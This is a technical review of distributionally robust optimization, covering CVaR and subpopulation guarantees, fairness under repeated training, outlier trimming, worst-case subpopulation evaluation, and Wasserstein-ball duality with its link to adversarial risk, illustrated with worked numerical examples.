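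A classifier that chooses its answers partly at random can have graded losses even when each answer is right or wrong. Zhai and colleagues imagine five models, each 90% accurate, with at least four correct on every example. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction leaves the average error at 10%, but no example has an expected error above 20%. The CVaR at level 10% falls from 1, its value for a single model, to 0.2. At half chi-square radius 0.1, the worst-case error falls from 23.4% to 14.5%. The benefit is lost if the shift can depend on the random choice, because it can then put extra weight on exactly the failures, as it can with a single model.

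Finally, the proof relies on the freedom to reweight every input separately. Suppose classifier A fails on all night-time images, which make up 1% of the nominal distribution, while classifier B fails on 2% of daytime images and 2% of night-time images. In the half chi-square ball of radius 0.1, A's worst-case failure rate is 5.4% and B's is 8.3%, because the ball contains distributions that give more weight to just the images B fails on, whether they were taken by day or by night. If only the proportion of night-time images can change, A's worst case is still 5.4%, but B's is 2%. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion and propose reweighting whole groups of examples, for which none of their three theorems holds.

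## Guarantees for subpopulations nobody has named

To reweight whole groups, someone must list the groups and record which cases belong to each, which is often impossible. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong point out in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) that lenders in the United States may ask loan applicants about race only to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. Elsewhere, the people a model serves worst may share a combination of traits that nobody thought to record. The alternative is to limit the average loss in every group that makes up at least a share α of the cases, whichever cases it contains.

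### A radius with a plain meaning

A distribution Q is a subpopulation of share α if

> P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α and some distribution Q′.

Patients over 80 are such a subpopulation if they make up at least a fraction α of all patients. Membership can also be partly random, so a group may include half the patients at one hospital and a tenth of those at another.

These are exactly the distributions whose likelihood ratio L never exceeds 1/α. If P contains Q with weight a, then the probability of any set of inputs under Q is at most 1/a times its probability under P, and 1/a is at most 1/α. Conversely, if L never exceeds 1/α, then P − αQ is nowhere negative, and dividing it by 1 − α gives the Q′ in the definition. Duchi and Namkoong note that this set is a ball of radius log(1/α) under the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio.

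The worst case is the largest value of E[Lℓ] when L lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1. The best choice sets L to 1/α on the highest losses until its average reaches 1, which happens once it has covered a share α of the cases. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss over the worst α share of cases, or the CVaR at level α. The dual problem needs only one number here. For any b,

> E[Lℓ] = b + E[L(ℓ − b)] ≤ b + E[(ℓ − b)₊]/α,

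and the two sides agree for the worst-case L when exactly a share α of the cases have losses above b. In the earlier example with losses from 0 to 4, the worst 40% of cases have an average loss of 3.5, and b = 2 gives 2 + 0.6/0.4 = 3.5.

For a pass-or-fail property with nominal failure rate p, the CVaR is p/α, capped at 1. If p = 1%, a group of share 10% may fail up to 10% of the time. At α = 1% the worst group always fails, because it can consist entirely of failures. Keeping the failure rate of every group of share α at or below a limit τ requires p ≤ ατ, which is milder than the squared and exponential requirements that chi-square and KL balls impose. For instance, a limit of 1% in every group of share 10% requires a nominal rate of at most 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 2,995 independent tests without a failure.

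A KL ball of radius log(1/α) contains all these subpopulations, because the KL divergence is the average of log L under Q and L is at most 1/α. A half chi-square ball of radius (1/α − 1)/2 also contains them, because E[L²] is at most E[L]/α = 1/α. Neither radius can be smaller, because conditioning P on an event of probability α gives a distribution on the boundary of both balls. At the radius of 0.1 used earlier, the half chi-square ball contains every subpopulation with a share of about 83% or more, and the KL ball contains every one with a share of about 90% or more.

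But the balls also contain distributions that put far more than 1/α times the nominal weight on rare cases. The table shows the effect for p = 1% and α = 10%.

| Ambiguity set | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|
| Subpopulations of share at least 10% | 10% |
| Half chi-square ball of radius 4.5 | 31% |
| KL ball of radius 2.30 | 64% |

CVaR gives the tighter bound for guarantees to groups of a given size. The worst-case risk over any f-divergence ball is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different levels, but Duchi and Namkoong say it is challenging to match such a ball precisely to a subpopulation size.

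### Minorities that leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service that loses the users it serves badly and then retrains on those who remain. A group's expected number of users in the next round is its current number times a retention rate, plus a fixed number of newcomers. The retention rate falls as the group's average loss rises. A group with slightly worse predictions therefore shrinks, counts for less in the next round of training, and gets even worse predictions.

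This can happen even when the model treats groups equally at the start. Suppose half the users have the value −1 and half the value 1, the model predicts one number for everyone, and the loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 gives both halves the same loss. But if a fraction exp(−loss) of each half stays, a small imbalance grows and the model ends up favouring one half. In a simulated classification task with two groups of 1,000 users each, one group had almost disappeared after 500 rounds of ordinary training.

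Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimised the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball in every round. They chose a radius of (1/α − 1)², with the divergence defined without the factor of one half, so that the ball contains every group of share at least α. A radius of 1/α − 1 suffices, and it is smaller when α is below one half. At α = 10%, their radius is 81 and the sufficient one is 9. For p = 1%, the larger ball raises the worst-case failure rate from 31% to 91%. They also prove that no group's share falls below α if the robust loss stays low enough in every round, but concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

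In the simulation, robust training held accuracy at about 80%, while ordinary training usually failed the minority after about 300 rounds. A second test used an autocomplete system and 1,000 responses from crowd workers, who retyped tweets in either African-American or Standard-American English, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers in their retention model to simulate departures over time. Robust training raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but left the majority slightly worse off.

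The majority can lose much more accuracy. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that repeated robust training converges to a stable model if the robust objective is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. They then trained linear classifiers on synthetic data with an 80% majority. In the setting where the data responded least to the model, ordinary training reached 89% accuracy on the majority and 54% on the minority. Robust training lowered majority accuracy to 69% and raised minority accuracy to 67%, and overall accuracy fell from 83% to 68%.

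### Bad luck and bad service

A case can have a high loss because the model is wrong about cases of its kind or because its outcome was a fluke, and CVaR does not distinguish between the two. Duchi and colleagues therefore let only the distribution of the input X shift and keep the distribution of the label Y given X fixed. The worst case is then the CVaR of the expected loss given X, rather than of the loss itself.

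The paper's example fits a line through the origin. The minority, 15% of the data, has negative inputs and no noise, while the majority has positive inputs and a lot of noise. An ordinary fit suits the majority, with an average loss of 1 on the minority and 0.8 on the majority. Of the 15% of cases with the highest observed losses, about three quarters are noisy majority cases. If we choose the worst 15% by expected loss instead, about 60% are minority cases, where the loss comes from the line rather than from noise.

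Expected losses are difficult to obtain because data sets rarely record them. If several annotators label each input, one can average the losses over their labels, and the estimation error shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of inputs or the number of labels per input, whichever is smaller. When every input is unique, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with X. Under this assumption, the best rate they prove for nine features is n^(−1/10), so halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. Their experimental results were better than one would expect from this rate.

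### Reweighting only chosen attributes

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) addresses a narrower problem, that of evaluating an already trained model. The evaluator chooses the attributes Z that may shift, such as age and region, or the length of a prompt. A subpopulation reweights the values of Z, and everything else keeps its nominal distribution given Z. The conditional risk μ(z) is the average loss among cases with Z = z, and the worst-case risk is the CVaR of μ(Z) at level α.

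This restriction avoids the collapse that Hu and colleagues proved for the 0-1 loss. The conditional risk is a failure rate, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so its distribution depends on where the failures occur as well as on p. In the earlier example, classifier A fails on all night-time images (1% of the total), and classifier B fails on 2% of images by day and by night. At α = 10%, the worst-case failure rates over unrestricted subpopulations are 10% for A and 20% for B. If Z is the time of day, A's rate is still 10%, but B's is 2%.

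The collapse returns if Z determines whether the model fails. This happens when Z contains the whole input and its label, or the input alone if each input has only one possible label. Most photographs have only one possible label, so using every pixel as an attribute gains nothing for them.

The evaluator can take α from the smallest group that matters, or can fix a maximum acceptable loss and report the threshold

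> α* = the smallest α at which the worst-case risk is acceptable.

A small α* is good because the model then performs acceptably even on small groups. With a limit of 5% and Z as the time of day, α* is 20% for A and zero for B.

### Estimating the worst group's loss

Li and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk by training a regression, with any machine-learning method, on one part of the data to predict a case's loss from Z. They then average the highest α share of its predictions on another part. This average is biased, partly because the highest predictions tend to be overestimates, so they add the average difference between actual and predicted losses within the selected group. If the predictions there average 0.30 and the actual losses 0.26, the correction is −0.04. Apart from small differences in the cutoff, the corrected estimate is the actual average loss of a group selected using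 other data. They repeat the procedure with the parts of the data in different roles and average the results.

The error of this estimate provably shrinks like 1/√n and is approximately normal, which gives confidence intervals. The regression can converge more slowly, as long as its error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). The proof also requires the conditional risk to have a positive density at the cutoff, so it does not cover attributes with only a few values, such as day and night.

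The remaining error tends to make the model look safer than it is, because the regression may miss the worst group. The corrected estimate measures one particular group, whose true average loss cannot exceed that of the worst group. The finite-sample bounds allow for this, but they contain an unspecified constant and a term for how poorly the chosen regression method can represent the true conditional risk. Li and colleagues call α* a certificate of robustness, but in practice it is an estimate, not a proven bound.

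Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, propose a similar estimator that treats the cutoff as a separate quantity to estimate. Li and colleagues argue that the paper's proof contains errors and that the estimator does not remove the first-order bias. The second criticism looks mistaken, whether or not the proof holds, because the correct cutoff minimises the dual objective, so a small error in the cutoff changes the result only to second order.

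### Drug doses and satellite photographs

The right dose of Warfarin, a blood thinner, can differ between patients by a factor of ten. Li and colleagues used data on 4,788 patients to compare four models that predict the dose. They set α to 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. They let all the patient features shift, including genetic markers and existing conditions.

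Linear regression did about as well as ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees at every α down to 5%, which supports using the simplest model. But for all four models, the squared error at α = 5% was up to six times the average. The largest possible ratio is 20, which would occur if the worst 5% of patients accounted for all the error.

The second application concerns satellite photographs in 62 categories of land use. Three of the four models were pre-trained on ImageNet. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, builds on a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Li and colleagues estimated worst-case losses on images taken up to 2013, then checked the models on images from 2016 to 2018. The losses in the table are cross-entropy losses.

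| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Loss, 2016–18 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–18 | Loss, Africa 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant risk | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

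On the older images, the DenseNet trained for invariant risk had the lowest average loss. When Z contained the metadata, such as location and cloud cover, CLIP WiSE-FT had a much lower worst-case loss than the other three, and the gap widened as α fell. Results on the later images supported this, especially in Africa. Overall, CLIP WiSE-FT and the invariant-risk model had similar losses on those images, so choosing by average loss would have done little harm outside the worst region.

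This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison of four models. The guarantee also does not explain the result, because photographs from 2016 are not a subpopulation of photographs taken before 2014. The best model still misclassified 62% of the African images.

### When the worst group is a pile of errors

A perfect classifier tested on data with 1% wrong labels appears to fail 1% of the time. Its apparent worst-case failure rate is 10% at α = 10% and 100% at α = 1%, the same as for a classifier that really fails on 1% of cases.

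*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this matters in training. On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether people will reoffend, training against CVaR or a chi-square ball gave lower and more erratic accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst of four demographic groups. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 training cases with the highest loss under an ordinary model, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 cases were gone. Both robust methods became stable. A follow-up test gives cleaner evidence, because the removed cases may have included correctly labelled but difficult ones. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ordinary training but badly hurt both robust methods.

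Their remedy, DORO, ignores the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each training batch and computes the robust loss on the rest. They tested it on recognising blond hair in photographs of faces (CelebA) and identifying toxic comments (CivilComments). The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
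| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

Zhai and colleagues got these results by using group-labeled validation data to choose settings and final models. They found model selection very hard without such labels. On CelebA, DORO worked best at α = 25%, although the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. In training, α therefore behaved more like a hyperparameter to tune than like the size of the group to protect.

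Discarding high-loss examples can also discard the people the method is meant to help. DORO's best ε on CelebA was 0.5%, so if the smallest group were also the hardest, trimming could remove more than half of it. Hashimoto and colleagues had already warned that high-loss outliers can look just like a minority. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filter can fail even when the task is only to estimate a mean. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses the combined problem for models that predict the time until an event. Even with known groups, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* that robust training on hospital records rarely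 beat ordinary training for any group of patients.

Outliers do less damage to certification, because an evaluator can leave them in the test data. Suppose the test distribution has a clean part with weight 1 − ε and arbitrary errors with weight ε. Every subpopulation of share α in the clean part then has share at least (1 − ε)α in the whole. With 1% errors and α = 10%, computing CVaR at 9.9% instead of 10% gives an upper bound for the clean distribution that holds whatever the errors are, though it may be loose.

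Restricting the shift to Z reduces the looseness. If the wrong labels are spread evenly across Z, the perfect classifier has an apparent conditional risk of 1% at every value of Z, so its worst-case rate is also 1%. The restriction does not help if the errors cluster, as they would if annotators regularly misread one dialect as toxic.

### Real communities and the choice of attributes

The worst group in the calculation may not correspond to any community that people would recognise, but the worst case is still an upper bound for real communities. If no subpopulation of share 10% exceeds the limit, then no actual community of that share does, including communities defined by several traits at once. Hashimoto and colleagues still accept the possible mismatch as a criticism of their method, which they call unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups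 at risk of discrimination are known.

The guarantee covers a community only if it makes up at least a fraction α of the data, and its share of the data may differ from its share of the people the model will serve. Li and colleagues cite a finding that less than 5% of participants in more than 10,000 US cancer trials were non-white. A guarantee at α = 10% based on such data would not cover non-white participants as a group, even if the model later served many non-white patients.

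Restricting the shift to Z weakens the guarantee further. A model may do worse on a community than on other people with the same value of Z, and the conditional risk averages this difference away. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. Groups with the same record may reoffend at different rates because of income or location, which the data omit. The researchers extend their bound to cover a limited amount of hidden variation, but the evaluator has to specify how much.

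The result therefore depends on Z, as Subbaswamy and colleagues showed when they evaluated a diagnostic model on its worst 60% of patients. This group had a very different age distribution from the full sample when the patients' features could shift freely, but the same age distribution when only the way clinicians order tests could shift. A hospital that expects testing habits to change but its patients to stay the same would learn little from the first analysis.

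One reply is to report the worst-case risk for several choices of Z. Adding attributes can never lower the true worst-case risk, because it only splits averages into finer ones. An evaluator can start with no attributes, which gives the ordinary average loss, and add them until the worst case reaches the CVaR of the individual losses. In the satellite experiment, adding the true label to the metadata made the estimated worst case much worse for all four models, which suggests they were also vulnerable to a change in the mix of land uses.

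No choice of Z or α extends the guarantee to situations absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model tested only in an emergency department. Reweighting the department's patients cannot show how the model would perform in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department.

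## The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball around the emergency department data can include distributions with intensive care cases, but the farther those cases lie from the emergency department cases, the less probability mass can move to them. The model's losses on the test set no longer determine the worst-case risk, because mass can move to inputs that nobody has tested. There is still a dual problem with only one unknown number, but each evaluation of it requires a search around every sample.

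### Splitting the transport plan by sample

Let c(z, z′) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from z′ to z, and let ρ be the largest average cost allowed. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, c is a distance d and ρ is the radius of the ball. For order p, c is dᵖ and ρ is the radius raised to the power p.

Take the empirical distribution on samples z₁, …, zₙ as the centre. A coupling specifies a distribution Qᵢ of destinations for the weight of 1/n at zᵢ. The shifted distribution Q is the average of the Qᵢ. Writing Eᵢ for an average under Qᵢ, the search over the ball becomes

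> maximise (1/n) Σ Eᵢ[ℓ(z)] subject to (1/n) Σ Eᵢ[c(z, zᵢ)] ≤ ρ.

Only the shared budget links one sample to another. Now charge a price γ ≥ 0 for each unit of movement. A plan within the budget leaves ρ minus its average cost unspent, which is at least zero, so

> average loss ≤ average loss + γ(ρ − average cost) = γρ + (1/n) Σ Eᵢ[ℓ(z) − γc(z, zᵢ)].

No average under Qᵢ can exceed the largest value of the quantity averaged. Hence, for every γ ≥ 0,

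> worst-case risk ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ sup over z of {ℓ(z) − γc(z, zᵢ)}.

Each γ gives a certificate, and minimising over γ gives the tightest one. The dual for divergence balls needed a second number, b, to make the new weights add up to 1. Here the weights always add up to 1, because moving a sample's weight of 1/n does not change the total.

Once γ is fixed, the n inner maximisations are independent and can run in parallel. They are the hard part, because for a neural network each one is usually non-convex and a certificate needs an upper bound on its true maximum.

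### Why the best price gives the exact worst case

Let V(r) be the worst-case risk with a transport budget of r. A mixture of two transport plans has the weighted average of their transport costs and the same weighted average of their risks. V is therefore concave, so each equal increase in the budget raises the worst-case risk by no more than the one before.

Suppose ρ is positive and V is finite. Then some line of slope γ ≥ 0 touches the graph of V at ρ and lies on or above it everywhere else. So for any plan, the risk minus γ times the transport cost is at most V(ρ) − γρ. This bound applies to plans that send each sample to a destination where the loss minus γ times the transport cost equals its supremum or comes arbitrarily close to it. The average of the suprema is therefore at most V(ρ) − γρ, and the certificate for this γ is at most V(ρ). Since no certificate can be lower than V(ρ),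 the two are equal.

This proof is a geometric version of a short one in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, who credit it to Zhang, Yang and Gao. Earlier proofs used heavier tools. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) turned the problem into a finite convex program for order 1, an empirical centre and losses that are the largest of finitely many concave functions. Previous methods had relied on global optimisation, with no guarantee of finding the optimum.

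Two papers from 2016 removed most of these restrictions. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, allow any nominal distribution P and a wide class of costs. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, cover every finite order and construct distributions that come arbitrarily close to the worst case. With a general P, the average over samples becomes an average under P:

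> worst-case risk = inf over γ ≥ 0 of γρ + E[sup over z of {ℓ(z) − γc(z, Z)}], with Z drawn from P.

Both papers require the loss to have a finite average under P and to be upper semicontinuous, meaning that the loss at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. For a pass-or-fail loss, inputs on the boundary of the failure region must therefore count as failures. Gao and Kleywegt show that the worst-case probability is the same whether or not boundary inputs count as failures, since mass can stop just past the boundary.

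The radius must be positive, though, because the dual can exceed the true worst case at radius zero. Suppose a model passes at 0 but fails on every input above 0, and P puts all its mass at 0. The worst-case failure rate is 0 at radius zero and 1 at any positive radius, but the dual gives 1 even at radius zero.

### The worst-case distribution

When a worst-case distribution exists, it moves each sample zᵢ to a point z that maximises ℓ(z) − γc(z, zᵢ), with γ at its optimal value. Gao and Kleywegt prove that at most one sample needs to be split between two points, so n samples lead to at most n + 1 points. This is because a linear program with a single budget constraint has a solution with at most one fractional choice.

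If the optimal γ is positive, the worst-case distribution uses the whole budget. If γ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest. Where V is differentiable, its derivative equals the optimal γ, so an evaluator can use γ to estimate how much the worst-case risk would rise with a slightly larger budget.

Sometimes no distribution attains the worst case. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the only sample is at 0 and the loss is max(0, z − 1). Moving a share 1/k of the mass to the point kρ gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance exactly ρ from the original. For large k, its average loss is ρ − 1/k. As k grows, a smaller share of the mass moves farther away, and the average loss approaches ρ but never reaches it.

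The same example illustrates a formula for piecewise-affine losses, which are the largest of several functions of the form a·z + b. Define the slope of a piece as the fastest rate at which it rises per unit of distance. At order 1, if z can take any value in the space,

> worst-case risk = nominal loss + ρ × the largest slope.

To see why, suppose γ is below the largest slope. Moving far enough in the steepest direction then raises the loss by more than the transport penalty, and the difference grows without limit, so the inner supremum is infinite. If γ is at or above that slope, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the supremum is the loss at the sample itself. The best γ is therefore the largest slope. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) derives the formula for centres with unequal weights.

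For other losses, the same argument gives an upper bound. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the risk anywhere in the order-1 ball of radius ρ differs from the risk at the center by at most Lρ.

The formula uses the largest slope anywhere, even if no sample is near it. In the example, the loss is flat around the sample, and the slope of 1 appears only beyond z = 1. If inputs cannot exceed 2, the worst case halves to ρ/2, because the expected loss rises most when a share ρ/2 of the mass moves to z = 2. Ignoring a known limit on the inputs leaves the certificate valid but can make it loose. When inputs are confined to a polytope and the distance is the 1-norm or the maximum norm, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn replace the formula with a linear program.

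### Distance to failure

For a pass-or-fail property, let dist(z) be the lowest cost of moving z to a failing input, which is zero if z already fails. At price γ, the move is worthwhile only if γ·dist(z) is below 1. The dual simplifies to

> worst-case failure rate = inf over γ ≥ 0 of γρ + E[(1 − γ·dist(Z))₊].

Suppose 1% of the mass already fails, 4% lies 0.1 from failure, 15% lies 0.5 away and 80% lies 2 away, and suppose the order-1 budget is 0.02. Moving the inputs nearest to failure first, then continuing outwards until the budget runs out, adds the most failures.

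| Distance to failure | Nominal share | Share moved into failure | Budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | already fails | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 4% | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 3.2% | 0.016 |
| 2 | 80% | 0% | 0 |

The failure rate becomes 1% + 4% + 3.2% = 8.2%. Setting γ = 2 in the dual confirms that no distribution in the ball has a higher failure rate. The budget term is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The failing inputs contribute 0.01, the inputs at distance 0.1 contribute 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032, and the rest contribute nothing. The sum is 0.082, so 8.2% is the exact worst case. At γ = 1 the dual gives 14.1%, a valid but loose certificate.

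The multiplier is 2 because the last of the budget moves mass by a distance of 0.5, which adds two units of failure per unit of budget. The first 0.004 of the budget adds ten units of failure per unit. Once the group at distance 0.5 is used up, at a total budget of 0.079, the rate drops to a half. A specification that limits the failure rate to 5% therefore holds only up to a radius of 0.004.

In Blanchet and Murthy's geometric description, the worst-case failure rate is the nominal probability of an enlarged failure region containing every input within 1/γ of failure, provided no mass lies exactly at that cutoff distance. In the example, the cutoff is 0.5 and a whole group lies on it, so only about a fifth of that group moves.

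Real inputs rarely fall into four groups. If they are spread evenly near the failure boundary, with a share g of the mass per unit of distance, moving everything within a distance u across the boundary takes a Wasserstein distance of gu²/2. A ball of radius ρ lets the failure rate rise by up to √(2gρ). With g = 1, a radius of 0.02 allows a rise of 20 percentage points, and a quarter of that radius still allows 10. Even a small radius can therefore raise the worst-case failure rate substantially when a model has many inputs close to its failure boundary. The bound Lρ does not help here, because a pass-or-fail loss jumps at the boundary and so has no finite L.

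The worst case also depends on the order of the distance. A radius of 0.02 at order 2 allows an average squared distance of 0.0004, which is just enough to move the 4% at distance 0.1, so the worst case falls from 8.2% to 5%. At order infinity it stays at 1%, because no input can move as far as 0.1.

In simple cases the distances have a formula. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider a system that is safe while its state z satisfies several linear constraints a·z < b. If the state can take any value, the distance from a safe state to a violation is the smallest value, over the constraints, of (b − a·z) divided by the slope of a·z. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the margin divided by the norm of the weights. Lower bounds on the distances are enough for a certificate, because replacing a distance with a smaller number never lowers the dual value. An attack that finds a nearby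 failure gives only an upper bound on the distance, which does not help with a certificate.

### Comparison with divergence balls

None of these distances affects the worst case over a divergence ball. The earlier figure of 5.4% for the half chi-square ball holds whether the passing inputs are barely safe or far from failure. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the worst case over a divergence ball is law invariant, meaning it depends only on the distribution of the losses under P, and that the Wasserstein worst case is not law invariant.

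A second model also fails on 1% of inputs, but its other 99% are at distance 2 from failure. At a budget of 0.02, its worst-case failure rate is 2%, against 8.2% for the first model. A third model that fails on 2% of inputs and has the rest at distance 2 reaches only 3%, so it is worse than the first on the nominal distribution but better over the Wasserstein ball. The result of Hu and colleagues, that robust and ordinary failure rates rank classifiers in the same order, therefore does not hold for Wasserstein balls. Training for robustness over a Wasserstein ball can favour a different classifier from ordinary training, even when the loss is pass-or-fail.

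A Wasserstein ball is also more informative than a KL or chi-square ball when the sample contains no failures. The worst-case failure probability over any KL or chi-square ball around such a sample is zero. Over an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, it is at most ρ/d if every sample point is at least a distance d from failure. With d = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, this bound is 4%. The Wasserstein worst case is zero only if the radius is zero or the model cannot fail on any input.

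Gao and Kleywegt use three versions of a photograph to show that a divergence can be a poor measure of similarity. The nominal distribution is the histogram of grey levels, from 0 to 255, in a low-contrast copy. The true image has slightly darker blacks and lighter whites, and the third version is so dark that most details disappear.

| Distance from the low-contrast copy | True image | Dark image |
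|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein distance | 30.7 | 84.0 |

Any KL ball large enough to contain the true histogram also contains the dark one. The true histogram is much closer in Wasserstein distance, because restoring the contrast moves pixels by only about 31 grey levels on average.

Blanchet and Murthy use a transport distance for a similar reason. An insurer might model its reserves as Brownian motion, a continuous random path that makes the probability of ruin easy to calculate. The KL divergence between this model and any process with piecewise smooth paths is infinite, however well the model approximates the process. A transport distance between the two can still be small, and any explicit coupling of them gives an upper bound on it.

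Wasserstein balls suit these examples because the shift is likely to produce inputs close to the original ones. This was not the case in the winter example, where the shift only made blurred images more common.

### Assumptions in the cost function

The cost determines which moves count in the inner supremum, and therefore in the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues assign infinite cost to changing a label, so the supremum ranges only over inputs paired with the sample's own label.

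A finite cost for relabelling can raise the worst-case failure rate substantially. Suppose relabelling an image without altering it costs 0.3. Every correctly classified input is then at most 0.3 from failure, whatever the model, because changing the label makes the original answer wrong. In the four-group example, the worst case rises from 8.2% to 10.3%. At this budget, no classifier with a nominal failure rate of 1% could have a worst case below 7.7%, even if its answers never changed when images were altered. A finite cost may be appropriate if labels can change their meaning, but otherwise the worst case includes a shift that cannot happen.

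Total variation is the other extreme, since it assigns distance 1 to every pair of distinct inputs. If the model fails on any input, every passing input is then at distance 1 from failure, so the worst case depends on the model only through its nominal failure rate. Gao and Kleywegt call this choice rather conservative.

Blanchet and Murthy state their theorem for finite costs. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) allows infinite costs, which can express the assumption that part of the data does not shift. It also allows asymmetric costs, so an evaluator who expects lenses to get dirtier could assign a lower cost to blurring an image than to sharpening it.

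A single cost also forces different kinds of change to share one budget. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a duality theorem for several costs, each with its own budget. The derivation is the same, with a separate price for each budget. For two budgets the certificate is

> γ₁ρ₁ + γ₂ρ₂ + E[sup over z of {ℓ(z) − γ₁c₁(z, Z) − γ₂c₂(z, Z)}].

One budget could limit changes in brightness and the other changes in sharpness, so that a smaller change in one would not allow a larger change in the other.

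A radius also means nothing without the units of the cost. The distance of 30.7 grey levels, for example, becomes 0.12 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Rescaling every feature by the same factor only rescales the radius, but rescaling one feature changes which inputs count as close to failure.

### When the worst-case risk is infinite

If the loss grows faster than the transport cost, the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius ρ. For example, suppose the loss is z², the order is 1, and all the nominal mass is at 0. Moving a share ρ/M of the mass to the point M gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance ρ from the nominal one, with an average loss of ρM, which grows without limit as M increases. In the dual, z² − γ|z| has no upper bound for any finite multiplier γ.

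At order 2, the transport cost grows as fast as the loss, so the worst case is finite. If m is the nominal average of z² and r is the radius, the worst case is (√m + r)², which is 1.21 when m = 1 and r = 0.1. Gao and Kleywegt conclude that the order of the distance should be at least the power at which the loss grows.

The infinite values in KL balls came from heavy tails of the loss under P. In a Wasserstein ball, they come from the growth of the loss far from the data, whatever the tails of P. They can occur even with a single sample, because the inner supremum covers every possible input.

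The problem cannot arise for a bounded loss, or for an upper semicontinuous loss on a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. In the second case, a worst-case distribution also exists, because probability mass cannot escape to infinity.

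## Between a claim about every input and a claim about one distribution

At radius zero, every ball specification is a claim about the distribution P alone. At a positive radius, the claim stays close to one about P for some balls but becomes a claim about every input in a region for others.

### Order infinity and adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to make the model fail. The adversarial risk at radius r is the average loss when an attacker can replace every input with the worst one within distance r:

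> adversarial risk = E[sup {ℓ(z) : d(z, Z) ≤ r}], with Z drawn from P.

For a pass-or-fail property, this is the probability that a nominal input has a failure within r.

Adversarial risk equals the worst-case risk over the order-infinity Wasserstein ball of radius r around P. Any distribution in that ball has a coupling with P that moves no input farther than r, so the loss at each destination is at most the supremum within r of its starting point. Conversely, moving every input to a point within r where the loss reaches or comes arbitrarily close to that supremum gives a distribution in the ball whose risk equals or approaches the adversarial risk. The equivalence appears as Theorem 1 of *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019).

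Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove the equality rigorously for every non-negative Borel-measurable loss. The set of inputs within r of a failure may not be a Borel set, in which case its probability may be undefined, so they extend the probability to a larger class of sets. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous, a fixed rule that sends each input to one destination attains the worst case, so an attacker gains nothing from randomising. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, covers finite samples and costs that need not be metrics. In that setting, the worst-case risk lies between the adversarial risk at r and the adversarial risk at any larger radius.

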